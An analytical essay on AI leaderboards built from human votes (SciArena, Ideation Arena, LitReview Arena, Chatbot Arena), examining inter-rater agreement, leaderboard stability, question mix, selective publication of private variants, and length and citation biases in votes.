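The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. It overstates how far raters agree, because some matches happen by chance. On SciArena, 44% of votes went to A, 45% to B, 8% were ties and 3% were "both bad". Two raters who voted at random in those proportions would match about 40% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

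kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With chance agreement at 40%, SciArena's raw agreement of 82% gives a score of (0.82 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 0.70.

Zhao and colleagues report 0.76 because they use a weighted kappa, which treats it as a smaller disagreement when one rater picks a winner and the other calls a tie than when they pick opposite winners. The paper doesn't give the weights. If a disagreement over a tie counts half as much as picking opposite winners, 0.76 would mean that raters picked opposite winners on only about 6% of pairs and disagreed over a tie on about 12%.

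Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way, but starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It can also handle pairs with three or more raters, and raters who each judge a different set of pairs.

The treatment of ties can change all these figures a lot. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. On 80 pairs they both pick a winner, and they pick the same one 60 times. On the other 20, one of them calls a tie and the other picks a winner. If each rater calls ten ties and splits the remaining votes evenly between A and B, the same votes give three different results:

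| How ties count | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| As a verdict the other rater has to match | 60% | 0.32 |
| As half a match | 70% | 0.39 |
| Left out | 75% | 0.50 |

### What the platforms report

| Platform | Verdict | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena | Better answer | 82% | 0.76 (weighted kappa) |
| Ideation Arena | Overall quality | 56.8% | 0.61 (alpha) |
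| Ideation Arena | Novelty | 54.4% | 0.59 (alpha) |
| Ideation Arena | Feasibility | 53.8% | 0.59 (alpha) |
| LitReview Arena | Overall utility | 86% | – |
| LitReview Arena | Literature coverage | 83% | – |
| LitReview Arena | Structure | 64% | – |
| LitReview Arena | Claim support | 56% | – |
| LitReview Arena | Research suggestions | 56% | – |

For SciArena's figure, a second researcher with a closely matching background rejudged each of 400 pairs, 100 from each of four broad disciplines. The LitReview Arena paper doesn't give its sample size. All five of its percentages match whole-number counts out of 36, so the check may have covered as few as 36 pairs. If so, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 94% on overall utility, and from 40% to 70% on claim support.

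Ideation Arena's two figures for agreement on overall quality are hard to reconcile. With the shares of wins and ties that Chen and colleagues publish, 56.8% identical verdicts would correspond to a kappa of about 0.27. Partial credit for ties can't explain the discrepancy, because alpha would stay below 0.4 even if as many of the disagreements as possible were between a tie and a win. The raw 56.8% is the safer figure to quote. The sample size is also unclear. Chen and colleagues say that at least two raters judged each of 3,888 pairs, which would take at least 7,776 votes, but their leaderboard totals add up to only about 6,440 comparisons. Perhaps 3,888 is the number of votes.

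### Why the figures differ

SciArena's agreement figure is much higher than Ideation Arena's, even though its ratings span only 322 points, compared with 619 on Ideation Arena. Raters should find it easier to agree when the systems are far apart in quality, so differences in quality can't explain SciArena's higher figure.

The tasks probably explain more. Two raters can check a SciArena answer against the same existing papers, but they have to guess how a proposed study would turn out. Peer reviewers disagree about research too. Bao and colleagues took reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that, leaving out the first reviewer's ties, a second reviewer's scores put two papers in the same order as the first's 61% of the time. Each paper had its own reviewers, some harsher than others, so this probably understates how often two people would agree if both read both papers.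 If Ideation Arena's ties were also left out, its agreement rate would be roughly 70%, so its raters seem to agree at least as often as peer reviewers.

SciArena's raters also had more in common. Each had an hour of training with a member of the team, which gives people a shared standard. The second rater's background closely matched the first's, while Ideation Arena relied on those long lists of fields.

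In LitReview Arena, raters mostly agreed about which draft they would rather start from, but agreed much less about which one supported its claims better. To judge support, a rater has to follow citations, and two raters with limited time will probably follow different ones. An overall preference can rest on features that both raters notice immediately. The 86% agreement therefore doesn't show that raters checked the citations and found the same problems.

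### Raters who disagree with themselves

SciArena also asked raters to judge some of their own pairs again at least two weeks later. Their verdicts changed on 6% of pairs, while different raters disagreed on 18%, which suggests that about a third of the disagreement between raters was inconsistency and the rest was lasting differences between people. Some raters may have remembered their first vote, particularly on questions they had written, in which case inconsistency explains more than a third.

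The gap between raters' agreement with themselves and with each other varies by discipline. In healthcare, raters agreed with themselves 91% of the time and with each other 87% of the time, so differences between raters added little disagreement. In the humanities and social sciences, the figures were 96% and 78%, so raters were consistent in their own preferences but differed more from each other. With 100 pairs per discipline, the difference between 87% and 78% could be partly due to chance.

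Ideation Arena and LitReview Arena report no such test, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement among their raters comes from carelessness and how much from taste. As a platform collects more votes, the effects of carelessness average out, but differences in taste remain.

### How weak agreement produces a stable leaderboard

Chen and colleagues dropped half of Ideation Arena's raters at random and refitted the ratings, repeating this 200 times. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from all raters. The ranking can be this stable with 56.8% agreement because each rating pools about 540 comparisons.

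If raters prefer A's proposals to B's 64% of the time, A leads by about 100 Elo points. Two raters voting independently would then pick the same winner only 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. But after 400 votes, the margin of error on A's share is about 5 percentage points, so A is clearly ahead.

Ideation Arena seems to be close to this extreme. Given the gaps between its 24 systems and the share of ties, two raters who shared a general tendency to prefer the higher-rated systems but otherwise voted independently would give the same verdict on about 54% of pairs, which is nearly the observed figure. The same calculation for SciArena gives about 44%, compared with the observed 82%. SciArena's raters mostly agree about which of two particular answers is better, but the winning system changes from question to question. Ideation Arena's raters agree about little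 beyond which systems are better on average. That is enough agreement for a leaderboard, but one rater's vote is weak evidence that a particular proposal is better.

The correlation of 0.98 is a little too high because each half of the panel is compared with a full panel that includes it. By a rough calculation, two separate halves would correlate at about 0.92. Most of that correlation comes from systems hundreds of points apart, which are easy to tell apart, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 is better than AI-Researcher, which is 17 points behind.

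Chen and colleagues also left out one area of computer science at a time and got an average correlation of 0.998. This is an easier test, since the largest area supplied only 27% of the reading lists.

### Why stability doesn't show that the raters are right

All these tests draw on the same raters, so they can't detect a bias that the whole panel shares. Of Ideation Arena's 105 raters, 81 listed large language models as a research interest, so a random half of the panel will include about 40 of them. Suppose the whole panel is too easily impressed by equations, and this adds 100 points to any system that fills its proposals with them. Each random half would add the same 100 points, so the leaderboard would be very stable even though those systems were rated 100 points too high. A bootstrap that resamples raters has the same limit, because it estimates how much the ratings would change with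 other raters of the same kind.

High agreement doesn't rule this out either, because raters agree more when they share a bias or have been trained, even if the training taught the wrong standard. The tests are therefore evidence only of reliability.

Raters from a different pool give a better check. Chen and colleagues ran small pilots with four biologists and four physicists, who each made about 50 comparisons between four systems. Agreement was again low, at 54% in biology and 56% in physics. But both groups ranked the systems in the same order as the computer scientists had: GPT-5.1, AI-Researcher on DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V3.2 alone, and GPT-4o. This is some evidence that the order isn't peculiar to computer scientists, though it is weak because the four systems span 464 points on the main leaderboard, so a different order would have been surprising. Physicists may also prefer output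 because it contains equations.

### Two camps behind one rating

A stable average can also fail to describe any individual rater. Suppose 100 raters compare systems A and B. Sixty of them prefer A nine times in ten, and forty prefer B nine times in ten. A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the votes and leads by 56 points. But A would lead by 382 points if only the larger group voted, and trail by 382 if only the smaller group did. No rater has the mild preference for A that the ratings suggest, and a researcher in the smaller group who follows the leaderboard will pick the wrong system.

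More votes only make the estimate of A's 56-point lead more precise. If the platform drops half the raters at random, A stays ahead about 97% of the time. But if a second platform recruits forty people from the first camp and sixty from the other, B leads by 56 points there, a shift of 112 points even though no rater's preferences have changed.

Agreement between raters can't reveal the two camps. Two raters picked at random choose the same winner 51% of the time, and this rate would be the same if all 100 shared one weak preference and each chose A 58% of the time. Repeat votes can distinguish the two cases. A rater from either camp who votes on A and B a second time picks the same system 82% of the time, compared with 51% for a rater with the weak preference. A platform that records who cast each vote can look for this pattern, and can publish separate ratings for each group if it has enough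 votes.

### Scientists rating ideas from their own papers

Bao and colleagues have the largest dataset on how scientists' preferences differ. They started with 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, 68% in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, some factual background and the authors' hypotheses. In one example, the puzzle is why borrowers repay group loans more reliably than individual ones, and the human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure each other.

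Twenty-six AI models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and the background alone. Each scientist received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. After passing a short test on the criteria, the scientist rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how likely they would be to study it for a new paper. Bao and colleagues call this last rating adoption.

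Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part. After exclusions, 5,259 scientists had supplied 25,139 valid sets of ratings, nearly five each. The 6% response rate is low, but the people who answered resembled those who didn't in age, publications, citations and past use of AI. The two groups may still have differed in how they felt about AI, which those records don't show.

Bao and colleagues measured how close each AI idea was to the scientist's own hypothesis, using a text-similarity score on which 1 is the closest match. Among ideas rated by the same person, an idea that was 0.2 closer scored about 0.26 points higher on adoption, even when the ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability were equal. The same 0.2 difference went with ratings about 0.7 points higher for probability, 0.5 higher for feasibility and 0.6 lower for novelty.

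Bao and colleagues treat the preference as a bias, and it may be one, but it could also be reasonable. Scientists who have tested a hypothesis can have good grounds to believe similar ones, and may want ideas that suit their laboratory's equipment and skills. Either way, the same preference on a voting platform would help whichever system happened to produce ideas that matched what the rater already thought.

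When the same scientist rated one idea a point more probable than another, adoption rose by about 0.31 points. An extra point of feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point of novelty added 0.12. Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists avoid risk. But the survey described the lowest probability score as covering ideas that were incoherent and logically flawed as well as probably false, so part of the effect may be a preference for ideas that make sense.

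**Field.** Social scientists were the least willing to adopt the AI ideas and medical researchers the most, with a gap of about 0.23 points after allowing for the quality ratings. Social scientists also rated the ideas lower on all three qualities. They gave less weight to probability, with an extra point adding 0.27 to adoption, compared with about 0.33 in biology and medicine. The fields did not clearly differ in the weight they gave to novelty. They differed only in degree, and much less than the two opposed camps in the example above.

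**Seniority.** Across all fields, adoption was 0.16 points lower for the most cited scientists than for the least cited. The difference was by far the largest in social science, at 0.51 points. It was about 0.06 points in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine, and the published standard errors suggest that any of these three could be zero. The estimates therefore don't clearly support Bao and colleagues' claim that senior scientists are more sceptical in every field.

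The scientists gave ratings instead of pairwise votes. A senior scientist's habit of marking every idea lower wouldn't change a vote, because it would lower both ideas in the pair. Seniority also had no clear effect on the ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability. This is mildly reassuring about SciArena's panel of students, who may rank answers much as their professors would, but it isn't conclusive because the published regressions don't test whether senior scientists give more weight to novelty or to probability. The preferences for familiar ideas and probable ideas would carry over to votes, since both were found by comparing ideas that the same person rated.

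The scientists also knew that AI had written the ideas, so low adoption ratings may partly reflect their feelings about AI. Those feelings would mostly cancel out on a platform that compares two AI answers. Because the scientists rated ideas from their own papers, the study doesn't measure how far two experts this close to a problem would agree.

Unlike votes, the ratings show the level of quality, and the averages in every field fell near the middle of the scale. But raters can't rate or vote for an idea that no system proposes, and all 26 models were less likely than the human authors to suggest that an effect or a difference doesn't exist.

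## The mix of questions and opponents

SciArena voters ask their own questions, so the overall rating gives the most weight to the most common kinds of question. Zhao and colleagues sorted 200 of these questions into categories by hand, then had GPT-4.1 label the full set.

| Kind of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual explanation | 33% | How freeform surfaces affect the design of optical systems |
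| State of the art | 25% | New trends in digital philology |
| Challenges and limitations | 23% | What stands in the way of characterising large RNA molecules |
| Methods | 9% | How to combine renewable sources into a stable power supply |
| Paper finding | 5% | Papers that use reinforcement learning for project scheduling |
| Other | 5% | – |

The first three kinds make up more than four-fifths of the questions, so the rating is a poor guide for a researcher who mainly wants help finding papers. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5 has a clear advantage at paper finding. But at 5% of its 357 comparisons, that advantage is based on only about 17 votes, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±165 points.

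The mix of fields also affects the ratings. Of the 102 recruited researchers, 42 work in engineering, 28 in natural science, and 16 each in healthcare and in the humanities and social sciences. In the published ratings by field, o3 leads in natural science and engineering, Gemini 3 Pro Preview in healthcare, and Claude 4.1 Opus in the humanities and social sciences. In the paper's text, however, GPT-5 leads in natural science and in the humanities and social sciences, perhaps because the text describes an earlier version of the data.

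### A lead that depends on the field

GPT-5.1 is 59 points ahead of Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, an open model from Alibaba, in SciArena's overall ratings. The ratings by field are less one-sided.

| Field | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | GPT-5.1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 1161 | 1006 | 155 |
| Engineering | 1077 | 1024 | 54 |
| Healthcare | 1055 | 1036 | 19 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 996 | 1091 | −95 |

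A 155-point lead means that GPT-5.1 should win 70.9% of votes in natural science. Trailing by 95 points means that it should win 36.6% in the humanities and social sciences. If a share p of the questions comes from natural science and the rest from the humanities and social sciences, the two models are level when

0.709p + 0.366(1 − p) = 0.5

The solution is p = 0.39. GPT-5.1 ranks higher than Qwen if natural science makes up more than about 39% of the questions, and lower if it makes up less.

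This example illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about the two models. GPT-5.1 had only 200 comparisons in all and Qwen had 263. If the votes were spread evenly over the four fields, the gap in each field has a margin of error of about ±128 points, so Qwen's lead in the humanities and social sciences could easily be luck. SciArena has 703 pairs of ranked models, and chance alone would make some of them look this different from field to field.

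The comparison between Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better-supported example, with 1,403 and 1,253 comparisons respectively. Their overall ratings are 10 points apart, but Gemini leads by 81 points in natural science and Claude leads by 74 in the humanities and social sciences. The margin on each of these leads is about ±53 points, assuming an even spread of votes, and repeat votes by the same raters would widen it. If all the questions came from these two fields, Gemini would rank above Claude once natural science made up more than about 48% of them.

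Comparing two models within a field is safer than comparing one model's ratings across fields. GPT-5-mini's overall rating of 1067 is lower than all four of its field ratings, which run from 1074 to 1125, so it can't be a weighted average of them. This is probably because each field's ratings were fitted separately, with their own zero point and set of opponents.

### Why leaving out one field changes so little

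Ideation Arena's ratings seem much less sensitive to the mix. When Chen and colleagues left out one area of computer science at a time, they found a correlation of 0.998, which is about what one would get if two pairs of neighbours in the ranking of 24 entrants swapped places.

But leaving out one area removes only a small part of the data, so the test can miss a reversal within that area. Suppose system A leads B by 100 points in seven equally common areas and trails by 300 in the eighth. A then leads by about 55 points overall and stays ahead whichever area is left out. The order would look stable, although a researcher in the eighth area should choose B.

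The task also stays the same, because the assistants propose a new method based on a list of titles and abstracts in every area. Changing the task can matter much more, and may be why o3 and GPT-5.1 rank in opposite orders on SciArena and Ideation Arena.

A stricter test would be to fit the ratings separately in each area and compare them. But with about 540 comparisons per system, each system would have fewer than 70 per area on average, so the rankings would differ a good deal by chance alone.

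### What fixed conditions remove

A platform's design also determines which skills can affect the vote. SciArena supplies the passages, so skill at searching doesn't affect its ratings, even for the 5% of questions that ask for papers. A model can win those votes only by choosing well from the thirty passages and presenting its choices clearly.

Ideation Arena's fixed instruction also removes differences in how people write prompts. In practice, a researcher can rewrite a poor prompt, ask follow-up questions and let the system search for earlier work. Being especially good with tools does not raise a system's rating in Ideation Arena.

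### Ratings that depend on the question

A platform could publish a separate ranking for each kind of question, but ranking rare kinds requires a very large number of votes overall. Questions about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of those on Chatbot Arena. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which would require around a million votes across all questions.

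They instead train a language model to predict every system's rating on a given question. They replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a strength for each of 130 models, then train the modified model on up to 1.5 million votes. The usual Bradley–Terry formula converts these question-specific strengths into win probabilities. Because the language model learns from similar questions, it can predict ratings for a question that nobody has asked before.

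The ordinary leaderboard predicted 41,507 held-back votes somewhat better than a coin toss would. Taking the question into account improved the predictions further, by several times that margin. Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each question to the model with the highest predicted rating for it. In January 2025 the router took first place on Chatbot Arena, with a modest lead of 25 points over the best single model.

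The method can also rate models for any chosen mix, such as one researcher's past questions. The ratings should be fitted to the average predicted win rates for that mix, because averaging the ratings themselves can put the wrong system first. Suppose A leads B by 600 points on 40% of questions and trails by 300 on the other 60%. The average gap is 60 points in A's favor, but A wins only 48% of the votes, because each comparison counts as one vote however large the lead. For GPT-5.1 and Qwen, the choice of averaging method hardly matters, moving the crossing point only from 39% to 38%.

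Later papers mostly accept that rankings vary with the question and look for practical ways to report this variation. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that the order of models depends heavily on a question's length and topic, and adds confidence statements so that users can avoid choosing between models the votes don't separate. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) proposes replacing the single leaderboard with a handful of rankings, many of them specific to one language and one kind of task. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface where users weight different kinds of question themselves and see how the ranking changes.

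Sparse data limit all of these approaches. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) divides Arena's questions into 30 clusters and fits ratings for 52 models in each. Its experiments then use five models that meet a minimum of 100 votes in total and just five in each cluster.

Research platforms have far less data. SciArena's 20,832 votes include only about 1,000 on paper finding, spread over dozens of models. A language model trained on those votes alone would probably learn little about narrow topics. A more realistic option is to let readers weight four fields and five kinds of question, and Zhao and colleagues have released the votes needed to do this.

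Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has tried to reflect expert use more closely by selecting questions. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added an Expert leaderboard in November 2025 that uses the 5.5% of prompts with the most specific and demanding content, along with eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including one for the sciences. Arena doesn't check raters' training for these leaderboards, so non-experts can still vote on expert-level questions.

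### Changing questions, retired models and unequal sampling

The mix can also change while a platform is collecting votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and found that Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model good at Russian would have gained points over this period without improving. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles it inserts into ordinary chats, which moved the mix towards longer and harder questions and more coding.

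Such shifts are a particular problem when a platform retires models. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two tasks, with the second task becoming more common over time. Model B beat model D in 90% of votes on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was removed halfway through, its rating included its early losses but not the wins it would have had later, and the final order of all four models changed. Of the 243 public models they examined on Chatbot Arena, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the platform listed only 47 as retired.

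Models also appeared at very different rates. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the smaller company Reka. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, extra votes make a rating more precise without raising it. But each battle gives the developer a real user's question, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

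"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment that trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions. The version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test (65.9%, compared with 66.5%). The gain was therefore specific to Arena-style questions. A language model judged the Arena-Hard comparisons, so the experiment doesn't measure how many human votes the training would win.

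### Publishing the best of several scores

Singh and colleagues' most disputed finding concerns private testing on Chatbot Arena, where a developer could test many variants under anonymous names and publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the site between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4.

Even if all the variants are identical, the highest rating will be too high, because it belongs to the variant with the luckiest votes. A rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points when the systems are close. The highest rating among 10 identical variants will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, and the highest among 27 will be about 2.0 above. The table gives the average inflation in points.

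| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 38 | 49 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real platform by submitting the same model, Aya Vision 8B, under two names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the dispute. Arena does too, since its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

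Arena replied that the margins of error on the two scores overlap. They do, but that doesn't answer the criticism. The scores of two copies of one model should differ only by chance, and a developer who can publish the higher one benefits from that difference.

Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena's own simulation, which used identical variants, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table.

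*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, explains most of the difference. It argues that the larger simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants. Suppose ten variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 1,000 votes. The best measured score will be about 35 points above the variants' average, with about 27 of those points coming from a real advantage and 8 from luck. As Arena says, helping developers find their best model is a reasonable use of a benchmark.

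The real advantage, however, is in winning Arena votes, and the public may never get the model that has it. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the public version. Selection also favors developers who test more variants. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

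### What Arena has changed

In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to pairs of models that meet often. In September it began labeling models that it had tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes. New votes dilute the bias from lucky early ones, but the bias disappears completely only if the platform drops the early votes. For example, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would cut a 14-point inflation to about 7.

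Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds a public list of retired models and requires at least one public model in every battle. Developers can still test several private variants and see the results before release. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit on the number of variants and permanent publication of every score, but Arena has adopted neither.

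The policy also states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often the platform shows each model. This is too strong when the questions change, because reweighting can correct for how often two models met but can't supply votes on new kinds of question that a retired model never answered.

### What the research platforms avoid

SciArena accepted only models that anyone could download or use through a public interface, which prevented developers from testing private variants there. It also published the researchers' votes, so no developer had special access to them, but any developer can now train on them.

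Ideation Arena has the most even conditions. Its pool of 24 entrants is fixed, every system answers every reading list, and the platform draws pairs at random within a list, so no system gets easier questions by joining late or leaving early. SciArena added models as they came out, so o3 could receive votes from spring 2025 but GPT-5.1 only from that November. Some of the 72-point gap between them may reflect different questions and voters.

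Neither design prevents people from quoting a system's best result, and small samples make this more misleading. If a model is equally good in four fields and has 50 votes in each, its highest field rating will, on average, be about 50 points too high. GPT-5.1 has about that many votes per field, and its developer could quote its natural science rating of 1161 instead of its overall rating of 1080.

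## What raters respond to: substance, presentation and separate qualities

A rater can prefer an answer because it is more accurate, or because it is longer, has more references or is better laid out. Platforms keep the text of each answer along with the vote, so they can estimate how much some of these features affect raters' choices.

### Style control

Chatbot Arena's organisers introduced style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked higher, and Claude lower, than users' experience suggested. The method adds a term for presentation to the Bradley–Terry model:

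P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that raters give to that difference. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalises z so that the coefficients of different features are comparable, and fits γ and the β values together.

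The estimate of γ comes mainly from how results vary between votes on the same two systems. If A does better when its answer is unusually long compared with B's, γ is positive. The model then applies this effect to the average difference in length. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are on average one unit longer. If γ is 0.25, one extra unit of length adds 43 points, so A's lead after style control is about 27 points. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, it would be impossible to tell from votes between A and B whether raters preferred A or preferred longer answers.

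When LMSYS controlled for length, headings, bold type and lists, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. But the size of a coefficient doesn't show how much a feature affects a particular system's rank. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the paper on a newer platform that uses the same method, Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025.

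### Length and citations on three platforms

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, fitted the same kind of model to about 12,000 public votes on systems that search the web. Zhao and colleagues did the same with the votes from SciArena.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.249 | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | – | 0.209 | 0.039 |
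| Supporting citations | – | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | – | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival gets about 54% of the votes on SciArena (a 24-point rating advantage), 56% on Chatbot Arena (43 points) and 58% on Search Arena (58 points).

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias and therefore more reliable votes. SciArena's raters may well care less about length, but the coefficients aren't fully comparable. SciArena gives both models the same passages and asks both for plain text, so their answers may differ less in length. One standard deviation would then be a smaller difference in length, and the coefficient would be smaller even if raters reacted to length in the same way. The coefficient also varies with the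 kind of question. On Search Arena, it fell to 0.156 for users who wanted to look up a fact, which is close to SciArena's figure.

Estimates from small samples also vary a lot. *RSI Arena* reports a length coefficient of 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) from its first stage of voting and 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) from its second. The intervals overlap, so the true coefficient may be the same in both stages.

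The two studies differ more over citations. Miroyan and colleagues used language models to compare claims with the cited web pages in about 800 conversations. Users favored answers with more supporting citations, and favored answers with more irrelevant ones almost as strongly. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. In SciArena, where o4-mini labelled the citations in 3,000 votes, raters favored answers with supporting citations and disfavored answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones.

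By a rough calculation, a coefficient has a margin of error of at least ±0.07 with 3,000 votes and ±0.14 with 800. The opposite signs are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but SciArena's coefficient of 0.039 for the number of citations could really be zero if it comes from the same 3,000 votes. The platforms also define the categories differently. SciArena's negative coefficient may come partly from contradicting citations, which Search Arena counts separately. Longer answers make more claims, so they tend to have more citations of both kinds, which may partly explain why both coefficients are positive on Search Arena.

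SciArena's result reflects well on its raters, but it doesn't prove that they opened the papers. An answer that misuses its sources may also be vague or stray from the question, and a rater could mark it down for that alone. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and the same caution applies to SciArena's.

### When length is part of the quality

Style control can remove some of what a platform wants to measure, because a better answer often needs more words. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting platform, warns that a style-controlled score "should not be read as pure skill".

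Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes that compared o3, SciArena's leading model, with other strong models. They listed four strengths of o3's answers, including fuller accounts of the cited papers and wider coverage. In one pair, both answers reported that the average number of meanings of the words children use rises quickly and then more slowly, but only o3 explained how the researchers had counted the meanings. A researcher would probably want that detail, but style control would count the extra words against o3. Zhao and colleagues also found that lack of detail was one of five common failures in weak answers.

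In Ideation Arena, length affects the ranking much more than the choice of raters does. Chen and colleagues added the difference in log length between the two proposals to their model and compared the new rankings with the originals.

| Verdict | Longer proposal preferred, systems within 100 points | Correlation of adjusted and original rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 0.84 |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 0.85 |
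| Feasibility | 56.5% | 0.79 |
| Significance | 55.6% | 0.88 |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 0.75 |

Dropping half the raters had left a correlation of 0.98. A correlation of 0.84 among 24 entrants means a typical entrant moves about four places, so it matters a lot whether the adjustment is right.

The middle column understates the effect of length because it covers only systems with similar ratings, and those ratings already include any advantage from length. If one system always writes more than another and the two have equal ratings, the longer proposal wins half the time by construction, even if raters care a great deal about length.

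The adjustment changes the ranking most for specificity, which Chen and colleagues define as concrete technical detail, such as loss functions and evaluation metrics. A proposal can hardly include such detail without getting longer. When the researchers read proposals from the lowest-ranked systems, they found that many resembled abstracts and lacked an analysis of the problem, so these proposals were short because parts were missing. For specificity at least, the adjustment probably removes credit for real quality as well as for padding.

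Past votes can't show how much of raters' preference comes from substance and how much from presentation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which developed a similar adjustment for a benchmark with a machine judge, estimates what the preference would be if both outputs had the same length. It does this by setting the length difference to zero in a formula, without anyone reading a shortened answer. A system limited to half the words might still write an excellent answer, or it might leave out useful material. Researchers could test this by giving every system the same word limit, or by showing raters full and condensed versions of the same answer. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. Until a platform has such results, it is better to publish both the raw and adjusted ratings and treat a system whose rank differs widely between them as uncertain.

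### What a rater can check

An attentive reader can catch some mistakes without opening the cited papers. In one of SciArena's failed answers, Llama 4 Scout discusses whether researchers formed new partnerships during the pandemic. The answer cites a paper for a claim about researchers, and its next sentence describes the same paper's findings about emergency managers.

Other mistakes are easy to miss. When asked for the most widely adopted open-source tools for forecasting load on cloud systems, o3 wrote that one tool "is still routinely used" and cited a paper from 2014, which can't show what people use in 2025. In the competing answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the literature rarely identifies such tools. Zhao and colleagues present this pair as an example of o3's better coverage and count its range of dates, from 2014 to 2025, in its favor. The cautious answer may have been more faithful,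 but it seems to offer less.

Ideation Arena's raters had even less information, because they judged proposals without consulting papers or websites. To judge feasibility, they were asked whether a proposal assumes datasets that don't exist, but a rater who doesn't recognise a dataset's name can only guess. Specificity is easier to judge, since a rater can see whether a proposal includes a loss function. Chen and colleagues also single out specificity as the closest of the four separate qualities to overall quality. They suggest that when nobody can verify an idea, its formal depth and consistency strongly influence the verdict. An elaborate but unworkable method can therefore beat a plain, workable one.

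In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) deliberately wrote flaws into answers and showed them to judges who included crowd workers, experts and language models. Overall, the judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

The better written a wrong answer is, the more raters must notice its error for it to lose the vote. Suppose answer A contains a serious error and answer B doesn't, but A is better written. Raters who notice the error vote for B, and 70% of those who miss it vote for A. If fewer than about 29% of raters notice the error, A wins a majority of the votes.

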